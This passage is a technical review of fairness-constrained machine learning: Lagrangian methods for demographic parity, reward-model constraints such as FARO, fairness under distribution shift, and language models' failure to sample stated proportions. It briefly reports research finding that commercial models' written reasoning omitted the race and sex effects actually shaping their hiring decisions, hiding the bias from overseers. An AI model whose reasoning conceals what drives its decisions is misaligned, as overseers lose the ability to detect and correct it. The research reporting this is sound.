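|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 28.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 29.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
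| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 43.8% | 56.3% | 31.6% |

If the multiplier starts at zero and increases each round by a fifth of the current gap, it moves through 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875 towards 0.10, and the gap halves each round. Above 0.10 the gap changes sign, so the same update lowers the multiplier.

Closing the first half of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and closing the second half lowers it by another 0.9, because the lender changes the least certain decisions first and then clearer ones. Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern on the public income dataset that Liu and colleagues used. Narrowing the gap from 13.5 to 7.4 points lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 80.3%, and narrowing it further to 0.8 points lowered accuracy to 79.1%.

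The smaller group's threshold moves more. If group A makes up 80% of applicants and λ is again 0.05, the thresholds are 0.53 for A and 0.375 for B. Changing one decision shifts a small group's rate more than a large group's, so it is worth giving up more accuracy for each change in the small group.

### From a population constraint to a cost for each case

The multiplier λ turns a constraint on the whole population into an adjustment to each decision. An applicant from group A with a 55% chance of repaying gets a loan when λ is 0 but is refused when λ is 0.10. The applicant is the same, but the decision changes because of how many other people the lender is approving. Once λ is known, though, the lender can decide each case separately.

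In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) built a general training method on this idea. Any program that can learn from weighted examples can fill the model's role in the game. With groups of equal size and λ = 0.10, the constraint adds 0.2 to the loss for each approval in group A and subtracts 0.2 for each approval in group B, which gives the following training set.

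| Applicant | Cost of yes | Cost of no | Better answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repays | 0.2 | 1 | yes | 0.8 |
| A, defaults | 1.2 | 0 | no | 1.2 |
| B, repays | −0.2 | 1 | yes | 1.2 |
| B, defaults | 0.8 | 0 | no | 0.8 |

Each example's weight is the difference between its two penalties. In each round, the program fits a classifier to the weighted examples, measures the approval rates, and updates the constraints' Lagrange multipliers and the examples' weights. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. On most of the datasets they tried, their method and the alternatives removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was a Dutch census dataset, where error rose the most.

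The method also covers *equalised odds*, which requires groups to have equal approval rates among people with the same actual outcome. It does not cover calibration, because it needs groups that stay fixed. A calibration constraint would average over a set such as "all cases to which the model gives 70%", which changes whenever the model does.

A developer can reach the same optimum by training an ordinary predictor and then adjusting each group's decision threshold. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) develops both this method and constrained training. Adjusting the thresholds requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision.

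### Two players with different losses

Agarwal and colleagues assume that a program can find the best classifier for any set of weights. Developers of neural networks rely on gradients instead, but approval rates have no useful gradient, because a small change in the parameters usually moves nobody across the threshold.

The usual remedy is to replace the rate with a smooth approximation. A common choice is the *hinge*, which increases linearly as a score approaches and passes the threshold. But the game then limits the hinge rather than the true rate, which may end up well inside or well outside the limit.

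Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the model's player needs a gradient in θ. The player that sets the prices just has to count decisions. Their *proxy-Lagrangian*, which they also describe in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018), therefore gives the players different functions:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \lambda_0\, g_0(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, \tilde g_i(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, g_i(\theta).$$

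Here g̃ᵢ is the smooth stand-in, gᵢ is the true violation, and the weights λ₀ to λₘ add up to 1. Training updates the model using the stand-in's gradient, but the weight on that gradient rises only while the true rate breaks its limit. The game is no longer zero-sum, which makes it harder to analyse. Cotter and colleagues still prove that a suitable rule for updating the weights nearly satisfies the true constraints, provided that the model's player nearly finds the best fit in every round.

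In one of their experiments, the hinge was too strict. The task was to predict which customers would sign up for a bank's product, with parity across five age groups and two percentage points of slack. When both players used the hinge, the final model predicted "no" for everyone. This satisfied parity perfectly, but the test error was 11.4%, compared with 9.4% for an unconstrained model. The final model from the proxy-Lagrangian met the constraint with an error of 9.5%. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers picked the best model from the whole training run instead of the last one. The errors were then 9.6% for the hinge and 9.3% for the proxy-Lagrangian.

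On COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend, the hinge was too loose. The constraint compared groups only among people whose true label was positive. On the training data, the final hinge model exceeded the limit by 0.128, slightly more than an unconstrained model, which exceeded it by 0.115. The final proxy-Lagrangian model exceeded it by 0.041.

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) write in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* that there is no standard, widely accepted method for training deep neural networks under constraints.

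### Why the solution can be a mixture of models

Training can alternate between models instead of settling on one. Suppose a lender has only two models to choose from. Model 1 approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, model 2 approves 30% of A and 50% of B, and model 1 is more accurate. When the weight on the gap in approval rates (A minus B) is low, training picks model 1. Model 1's gap increases the weight until model 2 becomes the better choice. Model 2's gap has the opposite sign, so the weight falls and training returns to model 1.

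Neither model satisfies parity, but a mixture does. If the lender uses model 1 for a random 40% of applicants and model 2 for the rest, it approves 42% of each group. The theory is therefore about *randomised classifiers*, which pick a model at random from a list for each case. Agarwal and colleagues use the average over all rounds, which could require storing hundreds of models. Cotter and colleagues show that with m constraints a mixture of at most m + 1 models is enough, and they find it by linear programming.

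A classifier that can set any threshold in each group needs much less randomness. Zeng and colleagues' optimal rule decides at random only for applicants whose chance of repaying falls exactly on the threshold. This randomness can matter when the data are coarse and many applicants share the same estimate.

### Are random decisions and separate thresholds fair?

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) states that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly. This principle seems to support a person who complains about being refused a loan by lottery, but a mixture of models can satisfy it if it applies to chances, because two identical applicants have the same chance of approval. A fixed threshold of 0.60 can violate it, because an applicant with a 59% chance of repaying is certain to be refused and one with a 61% chance is certain to be approved. For this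 reason, *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) proposes a random threshold, in a setting where applicants can pay to change their features.

Removing the randomness can make matters worse. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, studied how closely a fixed classifier can imitate a random one. Their construction typically gives similar people very different predictions, a problem that *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) sets out to fix. A simpler option is to keep the learned penalty weight on the constraint and use it to train a single final classifier. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) does this, accepting some loss of accuracy or a mild violation of the constraint. With two groups there is only one penalty weight to choose, so Agarwal and colleagues also tried a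 range of weights and kept the best single classifier. On test data it did about as well as the mixture. The objection to random classifiers is therefore strongest where the models in a mixture differ greatly and no single model comes close to the target.

Many people would also object that separate thresholds are discriminatory. At λ = 0.10, the lender in the example refuses a member of group A who has a 59% chance of repaying and approves a member of group B who has a 41% chance. US law restricts employment decisions that depend on protected traits such as sex. Some developers therefore use group membership during training but leave it out of the finished model's inputs. Agarwal and colleagues' method allows this, which they count as an advantage.

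Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that hiding group membership from a classifier can do more harm than using it openly. They generated hiring records in which only work experience affected hiring, women had less experience on average, and women had longer hair. A constrained classifier without access to sex nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than twelve years of experience whom the old process would have hired, and it helped some long-haired men. Separate thresholds for men and women would have kept the order of candidates within each sex.

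They saw the same effect with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "reject" to simulate bias. The constraint turned 43 predicted admissions into rejections, and five of those students were women whose other features resembled men's. At the same accuracy, the group-blind method brought women's admission rate to 77.6% of men's, and separate thresholds brought it to 78.3%. The group-blind method could not raise that ratio further, but separate thresholds could make the rates almost equal while losing less than one more point of accuracy.

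When groups differ in their chances of repaying, a parity constraint favours one of them whether or not the model is given group membership. Separate thresholds at least show how large the advantage is, though this does not prove that a higher threshold for one group is just.

### Constraints on a reward model

The same game can shape the reward model that guides a language model's training. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, present such a method, which they call FARO. Each human comparison of two answers comes with a group label, such as the sex of the user or of the person in the prompt. From the rewards of the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l, the reward model computes a probability that the preferred one is better. FARO averages this probability within each group i:

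$$q_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr) \mid \text{group } i\bigr], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimises the usual preference loss, plus a price on any difference between groups' averages that exceeds a chosen limit.

These averages smoothly approximate the share of comparisons that the model ranks correctly. The gap between two groups' averages can be smaller than the true gap, although Choi and colleagues state that it never is. Suppose the model gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.6 in every comparison in one group, while in another group it gives 0.9 in half the comparisons and 0.3 in the other half. Both averages are 0.6, yet the model ranks 100% of the first group's comparisons correctly and 50% of the second's. Choi and colleagues' algorithm also uses the smooth averages to adjust the Lagrange multipliers, so it lacks the check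 on true rates that Cotter and colleagues built into the proxy-Lagrangian.

FARO limits the number of constraints by comparing every group with one reference group, which is called *anchoring*. Three gender categories and three employment statuses make nine groups, so comparing every pair would take 36 comparisons, while anchoring takes eight. If each group's rate is within one percentage point of the reference group's, any two groups' rates are within two points of each other.

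Choi and colleagues give a bound on the violation that can remain after T rounds. It holds with high probability and, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

$$\rho + \frac{R}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\min}}}.$$

Here ρ is the error in fitting the model each round, R is the largest Lagrange multiplier allowed, and n_min is the number of comparisons in the smallest group. More computation reduces the first two terms. Only more comparisons from the smallest group reduce the third, and halving it takes four times as many.

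The proof assumes that the optimisation problem is convex, which is not true for neural networks. The assumption matters because FARO returns one model whose parameters are the average over all rounds, and each round starts from a new random initialisation. Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not generally average their behaviour, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the language models in the experiments.

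The first experiment used no language model. On ACSEmployment, a US census dataset, FARO reduced the parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007, while a method that adjusts thresholds after training reached 0.026. The gap without the constraint was uncertain (0.037 ± 0.026). Accuracy was 88.9% with FARO and 87.7% without it, a difference within the noise. The parity constraint hardly changed the equalised odds gap, from 0.112 to 0.111.

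In work on language models, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset of human preferences that includes demographic information about the people who gave them. They then used these models to choose answers in BBQ, a test of social bias. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the context doesn't show who did something, so the correct answer is that one cannot tell.

| Model | Bias, original | Bias, parity version of FARO | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, parity version of FARO |
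|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Bias fell in all three models with little or no loss of accuracy. However, the researchers compared the results with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data. For Gemma, which improved most, they took the original scores from published results instead of running the tests themselves. In a second test, they used the reward model to pick from ten sampled answers. For Gemma, this reduced average toxicity to 46% of its level without reranking, compared with 71% for the baseline. The other two models improved by only four to six percentage points over their baselines.

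### What the reward model's parity equalises

FARO's "demographic parity" differs from the lender's because it equalises how well the reward model matches human preferences in each group, which is closer to equal accuracy than to equal treatment. A reward model that averages 0.9 on this measure for men and 0.7 for women could satisfy it by falling to 0.7 for men.

Parity by this definition can also preserve a bias in the preferences themselves. Suppose annotators prefer encouraging answers when men ask about engineering careers and discouraging answers when women do. A reward model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.9 in both groups has perfect parity, but a policy that followed those probabilities would encourage 90% of the men and 10% of the women.

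Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that fairness transfers from the reward model to the policy. They start from the optimum under a KL penalty, where π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Here, a larger difference in reward between two answers produces a larger difference in their probabilities. They then assert that a smaller gap between groups in the reward model must produce a smaller gap between groups in the policy. This does not follow, because the policy also depends on the starting model π₀.

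In a simple example, two groups are equally large, each prompt has two possible answers, and β = 1. The starting model gives the preferred answer 50% of the time in group 1 and 20% of the time in group 2. An unconstrained reward model learns preference probabilities of 0.7 for group 1 and 0.9 for group 2, and a parity constraint moves both to 0.8.

| Reward model | Preference probability, groups 1 and 2 | Policy gives preferred answer, group 1 | Group 2 |
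|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.7 and 0.9 | 70% | 69% |
| Parity constraint | 0.8 and 0.8 | 80% | 50% |

The reward model without parity produces the more equal policy, because its stronger preference in group 2 happens to offset the starting model's skew. Here too, the right score depends on what the policy already does, which a constraint on the reward model alone doesn't measure.

A second result shows that the policy's fairness gap exceeds the starting model's by at most the square root of twice the KL divergence between the two models. A divergence of 0.02 allows the gap to grow by up to 20 percentage points, and at 0.5 the bound reaches 100 points, so it no longer limits the gap. The BBQ and toxicity scores do not test the transfer either, because they come from using the reward model to choose among answers, without training a policy on its rewards.

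## Do equal rates reached in training hold on new data?

Constrained training finds the penalty weight that makes the groups' rates equal in the training data. The rates may still differ on new cases from the same population, because the model fitted chance patterns in the training sample. If the new cases come from another population, such as a different region or a later year, equal rates may require a different weight.

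### Overfitting a constraint

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. A fixed model that approves half of each group in the wider population would typically show a gap of about two percentage points between the groups' approval rates in this sample, by chance. A flexible model trained to reduce that gap to zero can do so by memorising a few applicants from the group with fewer approvals and approving them, which doesn't raise the approval rate for new applicants from that group.

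The risk that rates equal in training will differ on new data grows with the number of models that training can choose from. If a developer chooses one model in advance and measures its approval rate on 10,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured rate within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. A guarantee that covers a million candidate models at once needs a margin of 3.0 points. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the margin exceeds 100 points, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any approval rate.

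*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a related condition for demographic parity. The gap between the two groups' rates in the training data reliably estimates the gap in the population if the trained model contains little information about the training sample, relative to the sample's size, and neither group is too small.

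### Setting the prices on separate data

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) keeps the proxy-Lagrangian game but gives its two players different data. One player fits the model on a training set, and the other uses a validation set to choose the penalties for violating the constraints. Memorising the training applicants no longer lowers these penalties, because the penalties depend on violations among other people.

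The proof relies on there being few Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint. One version of the algorithm rounds the multipliers to a finite grid, and the same multipliers always lead to the same model. There are therefore at most as many candidate models as grid points, and the validation data don't affect which models are candidates. With m constraints and a grid spacing of r, there are roughly (1/r)^m candidates. The margin depends on the logarithm of that number, m ln(1/r), however many parameters the model has.

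Leaving out constant factors, the violation that can remain on new data is at most

$$\underbrace{\varepsilon + R_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{one dataset}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{m \ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(m/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{two datasets}}.$$

Here n is the number of examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and ε measures how far the game is from settling. R_n is the model family's *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well it can fit random labels. It can be very large for a neural network, but the second bound doesn't include it. For a model of any size, its full formula puts the true violation within about three percentage points of the violation measured on the validation data, given two constraints, 10,000 validation examples, ε = 0.01, 95% confidence and losses that vary by at most 1.

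That guarantee concerns the difference between validation data and new data. The violation on the validation data is near zero only if what the model learned from the training set generalises reasonably well. The accuracy bound still depends on the model's complexity.

In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues gave the one-dataset method all the training data for both jobs and the two-dataset method half for each. They used simplified algorithms that the proofs do not cover. The next table gives averages over 100 runs of one of these algorithms. "None" means the model met every limit. The first figure for the two-dataset method is its violation on the validation half.

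| Data | Test violation, no constraint | One dataset, training and test | Two datasets, validation and test | Test error, one and two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.075 | none, 0.011 | none, 0.005 | 15.6%, 16.9% |
| Crime by community | 0.300 | none, 0.022 | none, none | 17.3%, 19.9% |
| Business listings | 0.278 | 0.026, 0.073 | 0.040, 0.072 | 22.2%, 22.1% |
| COMPAS | 0.046 | none, 0.038 | none, 0.004 | 35.3%, 37.8% |

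Only the income task had a parity constraint, while the other tasks limited error rates. The constraint required the rate of positive predictions for each of four overlapping groups (Black people, white people, women and men) to be at least 80% of the overall rate. On the income data, the one-dataset method already removed most of the violation, so there was little overfitting to fix.

On COMPAS, the unconstrained network had a violation of only 0.004 on the training data because it fitted those defendants closely. The penalties for violations therefore had almost nothing to correct, and the violation reappeared with new defendants. Setting the penalties on separate data nearly removed it but raised the error by 2.5 percentage points. The method did not help with the business listings, where the model broke its limits even on the validation data. The researchers chose larger networks than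 the income and COMPAS tasks needed to provoke overfitting, so these results probably overstate the problem for a well-chosen model.

Separate data do not help when the constraint applies to the wrong quantity. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) studies systems that predict people's outcomes and then make decisions based on the predictions. On real income data, a parity constraint on the predicted outcomes seemed to eliminate the disparity, but about a third of it remained in the true outcomes, an error that more data does not remove.

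### When the mix of cases changes

A classifier can treat every kind of person exactly as before and still lose parity in a new region. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the people in group A who would repay and 20% of those who would default. In group B, where the lender uses a lower threshold, the figures are 85% and 35%. If a share π of a group would repay, its approval rate is

$$\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{FPR},$$

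where TPR (the true positive rate) is the approval rate among those who would repay and FPR (the false positive rate) is the approval rate among those who would default.

| Region | Would repay, A | Would repay, B | Approved, A | Approved, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 56% | 45% |

The thresholds equalize the rates in region 1 by offsetting a difference in repayment. That difference does not exist in region 2, so the same thresholds make the rates unequal there.

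Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that this is nearly unavoidable. If a classifier is better than chance within each group, it can have parity under two different mixes only if the two groups' approval rates happen to change by the same amount. In the example, each percentage point of repayment adds 0.6 points to group A's approval rate and 0.5 to group B's, so a five-point rise in repayment in A would need a six-point rise in B. Equalised odds avoids this problem because it compares the 80% with the 85% and the 20% with the 35%, which do not depend on the mix. In a simulation, the parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2 as the mix changed, while the equalised odds gap stayed near 0.03.

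### Failures on real data

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. They adjusted classifiers to have racial parity in one state and tested them in the others, where the gap varied substantially. Time mattered less than location, as a nationwide model that had parity in 2014 still had it in 2018, although its accuracy fell slightly. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, trained a separate model for each state and found that gaps between men and women could widen over the same four years, so a stable national gap may hide local changes.

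In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They adjusted the predictions until the parity gap between age groups in a hospital's general units was 0.00001. In its cardiac units the gap was 0.078, slightly larger than without the adjustment. A similar adjustment for equalised odds raised the equalised-odds gap in the cardiac units from 0.05 to 0.16. Asiaee and Aryan's result about equalised odds did not apply because the cardiac patients differed in age, other illnesses and treatment, not only in the share of long stays.

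Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked at gaps in error rates rather than parity. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate on the other images. But in five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston had larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. Checking a model's accuracy at a new site is also not enough to establish that it is fair there. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* reports that, across US hospitals, the models' fairness did not vary in the same pattern as their accuracy or calibration.

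### Language models in new contexts

With a language model, the rates can change even when the applicants are the same. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race or sex. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With simple prompts, four open models had racial gaps of about two percentage points or less. When the prompts also included a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in one of them, Mistral Small, rose to 11 points. The same context produced gaps of six to nine points in the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones, and smaller gaps favoured women over men.

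Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers found no mention of race or sex in the written reasoning, so an overseer who read it would have missed the problem.

Editing the models' internal activations worked better than instructions. Karvonen and Marks used synthetic prompts to find the directions that encode race and sex, then moved every activation to the midpoint along those directions. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all the realistic tests, and usually below one. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In an earlier paper, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), similar editing roughly halved bias but generalized poorly to prompts with a different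 format.

These tests compare otherwise identical candidates. A model could pass them and still select two groups for interview at different rates because the groups' qualifications differ, so the tests do not show whether a language model trained under a rate constraint would keep parity. They do show that a rate measured with one prompt may not hold with another. The task also matters, as *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found bias when language models made decisions but very little when they summarised texts.

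### Preparing for a shift

If the shift is limited, an overseer can calculate how much damage it could do. Chen and colleagues prove that if the share of group g who would repay changes by at most B_g, and people who would repay or default otherwise look the same as before, then for two groups

$$\text{new gap} \;\le\; \text{old gap} + \sum_g B_g\,\bigl|\text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g\bigr|.$$

In the lending example, changes of up to ten percentage points in each group give a limit of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.11, which equals the gap in region 3. If both shares rose by ten points, the gap would be only 0.01, but the limit would still be 0.11 because it doesn't depend on the direction of the changes.

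Their second bound covers cases where some kinds of applicant become more common but each kind's chance of repaying stays the same. Suppose the applicants who make up half of each group become 20% more common and the rest become 20% less common. A lender who approves half of each group could then have approval rates that differ by up to 20 percentage points. On census data, the first bound overestimated the change from 2014 to 2018 but had the right order of magnitude. They applied the second bound to shifts between states, where it was useful only for some thresholds. To use either bound, the overseer must know what kind of shift to expect and how large it could be. Schrouff and colleagues' hospital data don't fit the assumptions of either bound.

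Robust optimisation builds the possible shifts into training. The developer lists plausible populations and limits the gap in the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta\; g_0(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{Q}\; \text{gap}_Q(\theta) \le c.$$

Each population Q then has its own constraint and its own penalty for violating it. In the lending example, approving an extra 0.5% of group B in every region would reduce the worst gap only from 11 points to 10.5. A larger reduction would require approving repayers and defaulters at more similar rates, which would make the classifier less accurate. The overseer also has to know the plausible populations in advance, and the guarantee does not cover any left off the list.

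Yang and colleagues tested GroupDRO, a robust method that gives more weight to the groups on which a model performs worst. It narrowed the gaps in the original data, but a method that removes demographic information from a network's features had the smallest average gap at new sites.

Developers can also reset each group's threshold after deployment. Asiaee and Aryan do this using recent cases whose outcomes are still unknown. For a lender, their method uses the model's scores to estimate what share of each group would now repay, corrects each score by Bayes' rule, and searches for thresholds that give equal approval rates with few expected errors. For example, if the share of group B who would repay rises from 30% to 50%, the method corrects a score of 40% to 61%.

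They tested the method on the public income dataset after changing the share of high earners in each group. Adaptation reduced the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. In a simulation, resetting the thresholds without correcting the scores did almost as well, with a gap of 0.023 compared with 0.020 when the scores were also corrected. Parity alone therefore requires little more than recent counts of decisions by group. Correcting the scores also requires assuming that only the mix within each group has changed.

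The overseer must know each person's group and have enough recent cases. With 500 people per group and half of them approved, chance alone typically produces a gap of two or three percentage points between the groups' approval rates, so very frequent resets would mostly respond to chance differences. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies similar corrections to the predictions of closed language models, using labelled examples from the task. If a language model screens résumés for many employers, the overseer would need separate counts for each one, and a change in an employer's prompt could make the old counts useless.

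## How can a language model learn to produce outputs in stated proportions?

When a language model writes biographies or simulates survey respondents, the proportions in its outputs come from the probabilities it gives to whole outputs. Training has to change those probabilities by the right amount, because the model has no threshold that can be moved the way a lender moves one to restore equal approval rates.

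The fault is easiest to see when the prompt states the proportions. Arabi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to flip a coin that lands on heads with probability 0.005. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Much larger models have the same fault. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o a distribution, asked for one draw, and repeated the request 200 times. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, every answer was A. When they swapped the percentages, the answers moved to B, so the model was responding to the instruction. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

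The error measure was *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and 0.3 for a model that always answers A when the target is 70/30. Eight ways of asking for a single draw, including step-by-step reasoning, each had an average distance between 0.43 and 0.52 over five targets. The average was 0.03 when the model wrote out the whole distribution in one reply.

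A model can write out a distribution stated in its prompt by doing little more than copying. A test on opinion surveys is more informative because the prompt did not contain the answer. On 100 questions from US surveys, GPT-4o's description of how the public had answered was 0.22 away from the real result. When the model instead played 100 different respondents, one per call, the pooled answers were 0.46 away. In 57% of the cases that Jang and colleagues repeated 50 times, the same simulated respondent gave the same answer every time.

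Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities, does not fix this. For some targets, the logits of the two most likely answers differed by more than 14. At a temperature of 2, the highest setting available, a gap of 14 still gives the second answer a probability of about 0.1%. Getting a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature of about 17.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, show how the fault could help an attacker. They told three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. An attacker who knows the pattern strikes the least inspected server. This attack would succeed 75% of the time if each server were equally likely to be inspected, but 96.6% to 99.9% of the time against the models' actual choices.

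Base models come closer to the target proportions than models that have had further training. Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit and read off the probability of each one. The base version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave every digit a probability between 5% and 14%, while its reasoning version gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. Jang and colleagues followed an earlier OLMo model through its training and found that its average distance from the target grew at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

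The last two increases are expected, because fixed rewards favour a single top-scoring output. Such rewards cannot explain the first increase, or the similar one in a Mistral model whose developers describe no reward training. Training on examples teaches a model the proportions in those examples, and developers presumably did not choose examples that contain random draws in the right proportions.

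A developer who knows the exact probabilities can get the randomness from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, and Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters reliably converted it into a draw from a uniform or bell-shaped distribution. For a 70/30 target, the rule would be to answer A if the number is below 0.7. Letting Gemini models run code was less reliable. The models wrote sensible programs, but the software that ran the programs apparently started from the same state each time and so produced the same number. Telling the models in the prompt to seed the generator from the clock fixed this.

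Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that an outside generator cannot help when a user asks for a random city, because nobody has listed the valid answers or their probabilities. For such requests, the model's own probabilities have to be right.

### Building one target into the model

Generation with Distributional Control, a method Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2020, sets the target proportion when the model is trained. The overseer chooses a feature φ, such as 1 for a woman's biography and 0 for a man's, and states what its average should be across the model's outputs. Many distributions have that average. For example, a model could reach 50% by writing the same woman's biography half the time. The method therefore picks the distribution that meets the target with the smallest KL divergence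 from the original model π₀.

That distribution has a simple form. Changing how often one woman's biography appears relative to another's would add to the divergence without helping to reach the target, so the closest distribution keeps those ratios as they were. Only the balance between women and men changes. The method multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends on its feature, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

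$$p(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\bigl(\lambda\, \phi(y)\bigr).$$

For the biographies, the factor is e^λ for a woman's life and 1 for a man's. The original model wrote about women 7.4% of the time, so equal shares require 0.074·e^λ = 0.926. This gives

$$\lambda = \ln\frac{0.926}{0.074} \approx 2.53,$$

and each woman's biography becomes about 12.5 times as likely relative to each man's.

The formula matches the optimum of reward training under a KL penalty with β = 1, where each biography of a woman earns a bonus of λ. Generation with Distributional Control calculates λ from the mix of the model's own outputs, whereas an overseer who scores one biography at a time would have to guess it.

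Training has two steps, and the first finds λ. The developer samples texts from the original model, gives each a weight of exp(λφ), and adjusts λ until the weighted average of φ reaches the target. If 74 of 1,000 sampled biographies are about women, giving each of those a weight of 12.5 makes them count for as much as the 926 about men. With several features, each has its own λ, and the developer has to fit them all together because raising the share of scientists, for example, may change the share of women.

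The second step trains a model to write in the new proportions. The formula for p gives the relative probability of two finished texts, but generating text requires probabilities for each next token. The algorithm therefore samples a text y from a proposal distribution q, initially the original model. It then raises the trained model's log-probability of that text, with a weight proportional to p(y)/q(y). Whenever the trained model is closer to p than q is, it replaces q. If the proposal differs from the original model only in its share of women, the weights are as follows.

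| Share of women in the proposal | Weight of a woman's life | Weight of a man's life |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 6.76 | 0.54 |
| 36% | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weight of a woman's biography falls as such biographies become more common, so the push towards women stops at an even split.

In the experiment, the share rose from 7.4% to only about 36%, short of the 50% target (Khalifa and colleagues give 35.6% in their text and 36.7% in a table). They say the main difficulty is in the second step, where a model that writes one token at a time has to approximate p. The first step may also have contributed to the shortfall. They stopped adjusting λ once the squared distance from the target fell below 0.01, so for a single feature they would have accepted a weighted share of 40% instead of 50%.

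The method was better at lowering shares than at raising them. When Khalifa and colleagues set targets for four professions at once, the share of biographies about sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and the share about business from 10.9% to 10.2%, both close to their targets of 10%. Science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 31.6%, against targets of 40%. When a kind of text is rare, the model at first has to learn it from a few heavily weighted samples. In another test, with targets of 100% scientists and 50% women, 75% of the biographies were about scientists and 29% about women.

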